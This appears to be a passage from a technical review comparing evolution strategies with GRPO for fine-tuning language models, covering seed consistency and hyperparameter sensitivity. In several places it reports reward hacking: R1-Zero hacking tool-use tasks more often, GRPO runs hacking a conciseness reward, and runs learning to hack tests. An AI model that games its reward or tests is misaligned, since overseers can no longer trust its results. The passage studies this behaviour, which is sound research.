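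The *Countdown-Code* results on HumanEval are also a reason to test the finished models on unfamiliar tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks, and finds that R1-Zero hacks at a substantially higher rate. The same comparison between ES-tuned and GRPO-tuned versions of one model would show whether the training method affects hacking beyond the task the model trained on.

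## Consistency across seeds and settings

A method that hacks its reward on only some runs is unreliable, and Qiu and colleagues list reliability as a separate advantage of ES over reinforcement learning. They claim that ES gives nearly the same result when only the random seed changes, that the same settings work on many models, and that results change little when the settings do. Any of these could be true without the others. The claim about seeds has reasonable support, but only on the training task. The evidence for the other two is weaker.

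A training seed fixes the random choices in a run. In GRPO these include every token the model samples. In ES with greedy decoding and a fixed set of training problems, the seed determines only the perturbations. Testing can also add randomness, for example through sampled answers, so the spread between runs may overstate how much training varied.

### The 15.5 figure

Qiu and colleagues ran each setting of their conciseness experiment, which rewards short answers, with four seeds. They report that the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times that of ES. That ratio compares the largest GRPO value in their table (0.062) with the smallest ES value (0.004), which correspond to about 124 and 8 characters of answer length. The ratio is about 5 for the smallest GRPO value (0.038) and the larger ES value (0.008), and about 9 for the average GRPO and ES values.

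Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If two methods varied equally, their estimates from four runs each would still differ by a factor of 3.9 or more about 5% of the time, assuming Gaussian results. Even the ratio of 5 is larger than that, so ES probably did vary less in this experiment, though how much less is uncertain.

The table leaves out the runs in which GRPO hacked the reward. This doesn't affect the 15.5 figure, because the 0.062 value comes from a setting where no run hacked the reward. But it makes GRPO look more consistent at the two settings where only some runs did.

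The results for the KL penalty β also suggest that GRPO was noisy. GRPO's mean reward passed 0.85 at β = 0.0167 and β = 0.0464 but not at 0.0278, the value between them. The penalty itself is unlikely to cause this unevenness, but a standard deviation of around 0.05 over four runs could easily do so.

ES was less consistent in how far it moved the model's outputs than in the reward it reached. The standard deviation of its KL divergence was 26% to 35% of the mean, compared with less than 1% for its reward. For GRPO, the standard deviation of the KL divergence was 51% to 86% of the mean.

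### Three seeds on four tasks

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence with three seeds per method. The table shows percent accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, with the standard deviation over seeds. They tested the original model separately for each method, and the "untrained" columns give its standard deviation.

| Task just trained | ES | Untrained, ES tests | GRPO | Untrained, GRPO tests |
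|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 74.5 ± 0.7 | 0.2 | 69.2 ± 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 71.7 ± 0.4 | 0.4 | 69.8 ± 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Chemistry | 74.9 ± 1.0 | 0.3 | 64.5 ± 7.3 | 0.7 |
| BoolQ | 87.5 ± 0.6 | 0.2 | 89.8 ± 1.3 | 1.4 |

Hoy and colleagues say that all their tests used greedy decoding, and the untrained model is the same in the GRPO and ES tests, so its scores should barely vary. Yet its mathematics score averaged 66.2% in the GRPO tests, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and 61.4% in the ES tests. Even drawing 500 new questions for each test would typically give a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so something in the GRPO tests added noise unrelated to training.

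If testing noise is independent of training noise, subtracting the testing variance leaves GRPO with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points on Countdown, 4.3 on mathematics and 7.3 on chemistry, and no variation on BoolQ. ES was still steadier on three of the four tasks, but each method had only three seeds. With so few, two equally variable methods would show standard deviations that differ by a factor of 6 or more about 5% of the time.

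Much of GRPO's variation on chemistry may come from one bad run. Chemistry training changed the model's outputs on BoolQ by a median KL divergence of 0.04, but by 4.4 in one of the three runs. A developer might prefer one bad run to constant small variation, because they can easily spot the bad run and repeat it.

ES also generated more answers, 600,000 per task compared with about 40,000 for GRPO, and Hoy and colleagues estimate that it used 3.7 times as much computation. GRPO's results would probably have varied less if it had generated more answers per update.

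### Steady on the task, unsteady elsewhere

Hoy and colleagues also tracked Countdown accuracy while the model trained on the other three tasks.

| After training on | Countdown accuracy, ES | Countdown accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 74.5 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 4.9 |
| Mathematics | 75.4 ± 0.3 | 70.3 ± 3.5 |
| Chemistry | 72.7 ± 1.0 | 70.7 ± 4.0 |
| BoolQ | 64.9 ± 8.8 | 70.5 ± 3.8 |

On the first task learned, GRPO's standard deviation stayed at about 4 points, while ES's rose from 0.7 to 8.8 by the end.

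The random walk in the weights may explain this. The reward pulls every run towards good performance on the current task, but nothing protects the model's other abilities, and the seed determines which of them the walk damages. The same pattern appears in Schweighofer and colleagues' runs with a population of 30, where the gain on Countdown barely varied between seeds but the change on HellaSwag varied widely. A larger population reduced that variation.

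Two ES runs can have nearly the same score and very different weights. After Countdown training, the weights of Hoy and colleagues' ES model were a distance of about 87 from the original weights. If two seeds produce independent random walks that each end that far from the start, the finished models will be about 123 apart, further from each other than from the starting point. Their outputs can differ too. Chemistry training caused a KL divergence on chemistry questions that ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 across the three ES runs, although the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 1 point.

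### How much GRPO varies in other studies

GRPO is sometimes more consistent than this. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO results from three training seeds on models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Accuracy, averaged over 32 answers per problem and six mathematics benchmarks, was 48.4 ± 0.46 for the smaller model and 58.9 ± 0.44 for the larger one. Averaging over benchmarks explains only part of the low spread, since the average would still vary by about 2 points if each benchmark varied independently by 5.

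*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) compares GRPO with five other reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-4B, again with three training seeds, and finds little variation between seeds for any of them. That model had already been trained extensively on reasoning, which leaves less room for runs to diverge. GRPO can also fail consistently. In Wu and Tang's experiments, runs with all five seeds went through the same three phases as they learned to hack the tests.

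ES results can vary widely between seeds when the task has a rarely found exploit that gives very high scores. In the Atari experiments of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, only one of the three Qbert runs found such an exploit, a bug in the game.

Other comparisons of ES with GRPO used several seeds but give less evidence about which method is steadier. Sarkar and colleagues trained three seeds of each method on Countdown and three on GSM8K, using a 7-billion-weight model for GSM8K. EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO, and also did better on GSM8K. The 12-point lead is good evidence that EGGROLL was more accurate on Countdown under their equal-time conditions, but three seeds are too few to measure a difference in spread unless it is very large.

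The largest set of repeated runs in the EGGROLL paper covers 16 games and simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each, using small networks trained from scratch. EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven tasks, about as well on seven and worse on two. The error bands in the summary plot are standard errors, which for 10 seeds are about a third of the standard deviation. They show how precisely the average is known, and reading them as the spread between runs would make the method look more consistent than it is.

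### One setting for seven models

Qiu and colleagues ran ES on Countdown with the same noise scale, step size and population size for seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and it improved all of them. They report that reinforcement learning failed on some models even though they tuned its settings for each one.

The failures come from the two small open-source programs, which barely improved Qwen2.5-0.5B. The VERL version of GRPO used one default configuration for every model: a learning rate of 0.000001, groups of eight answers and a KL penalty of 0.001. It also improved all seven models, by 13 to 39 points. ES gained more on every model, but the difference in robustness is largely due to the implementations.

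The same ES settings may work for different models because z-scoring fixes the step length and because a noise scale of 0.001 is a similar fraction of a typical weight in models of different sizes.

The ES settings did change somewhat between tasks and studies.

| Experiment | Noise scale σ | Step size α | Population | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 30 | 500 |
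| Qiu and colleagues, Sudoku | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 32 | 2,500 |
| Qiu and colleagues, ARC-AGI | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Qiu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 30 | 160 to 336 |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 30 | 100 or 300 |

The values are close together, which is encouraging for someone starting a new task. But they agree partly because Hoy and colleagues followed Qiu and colleagues in setting α to half of σ, and kept that ratio in all three settings they tried. The mathematics experiment also involved some manual adjustment, since one of its three checkpoints came from 160 updates followed by 10 more at half the step size.

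In their control experiments, Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each method on each of the 16 tasks, so the results don't show that one setting works everywhere.

### Sensitivity to the settings

GRPO has more settings than ES, and some of them have narrow safe ranges. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, lists the learning-rate schedule and the clipping range as the most sensitive. For GRPO, it recommends clipping limits of 0.28 for increases in a token's probability and 0.2 for decreases. GSPO, a related method that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token, needs a limit of about 0.0003. Using 0.2 for GSPO makes training fail immediately with invalid numbers.

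The same guide warns that a learning rate of 0.00001 makes small models collapse, and that the KL penalty should be at least 0.001. Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates on a 4-billion-weight model and chose 0.00001, with no KL penalty. Their runs mostly worked, though one chemistry run changed the model drastically. Good GRPO settings evidently depend on the rest of the setup.

The range can be narrow. In the conciseness experiment, GRPO learned almost nothing at a learning rate of 0.000003 and sometimes hacked the reward at 0.000005, which is less than twice as high.

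In the same experiment, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.0015 barely changed the reward ES reached but tripled the KL divergence. Since α was always half of σ, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Larger changes in σ hurt training much more. Using a quarter of the usual value greatly slowed Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku training, and using four times the usual value ruined most of Kaya and Hashemi's EGGROLL runs.

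Hoy and colleagues found that 300 updates beat 100 on every task when the model trained on that task alone, but caused sharp losses on earlier tasks when it trained on them in sequence. A developer who tunes the length of an ES run only on the task being trained will tend to train for too long and harm the model's other abilities.

Zheng and colleagues' Sudoku agents were sensitive to the sampling temperature when trained with GRPO and to the final value of σ when trained with ES.

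These experiments vary different settings over different ranges, so they don't show which method is more sensitive overall. A better test would draw the same number of random configurations for each method from ranges fixed in advance, give every run the same amount of computation, and compare the full distributions of final scores. Comparing only the best configurations would leave out the failures that increase the computation needed to tune a method.
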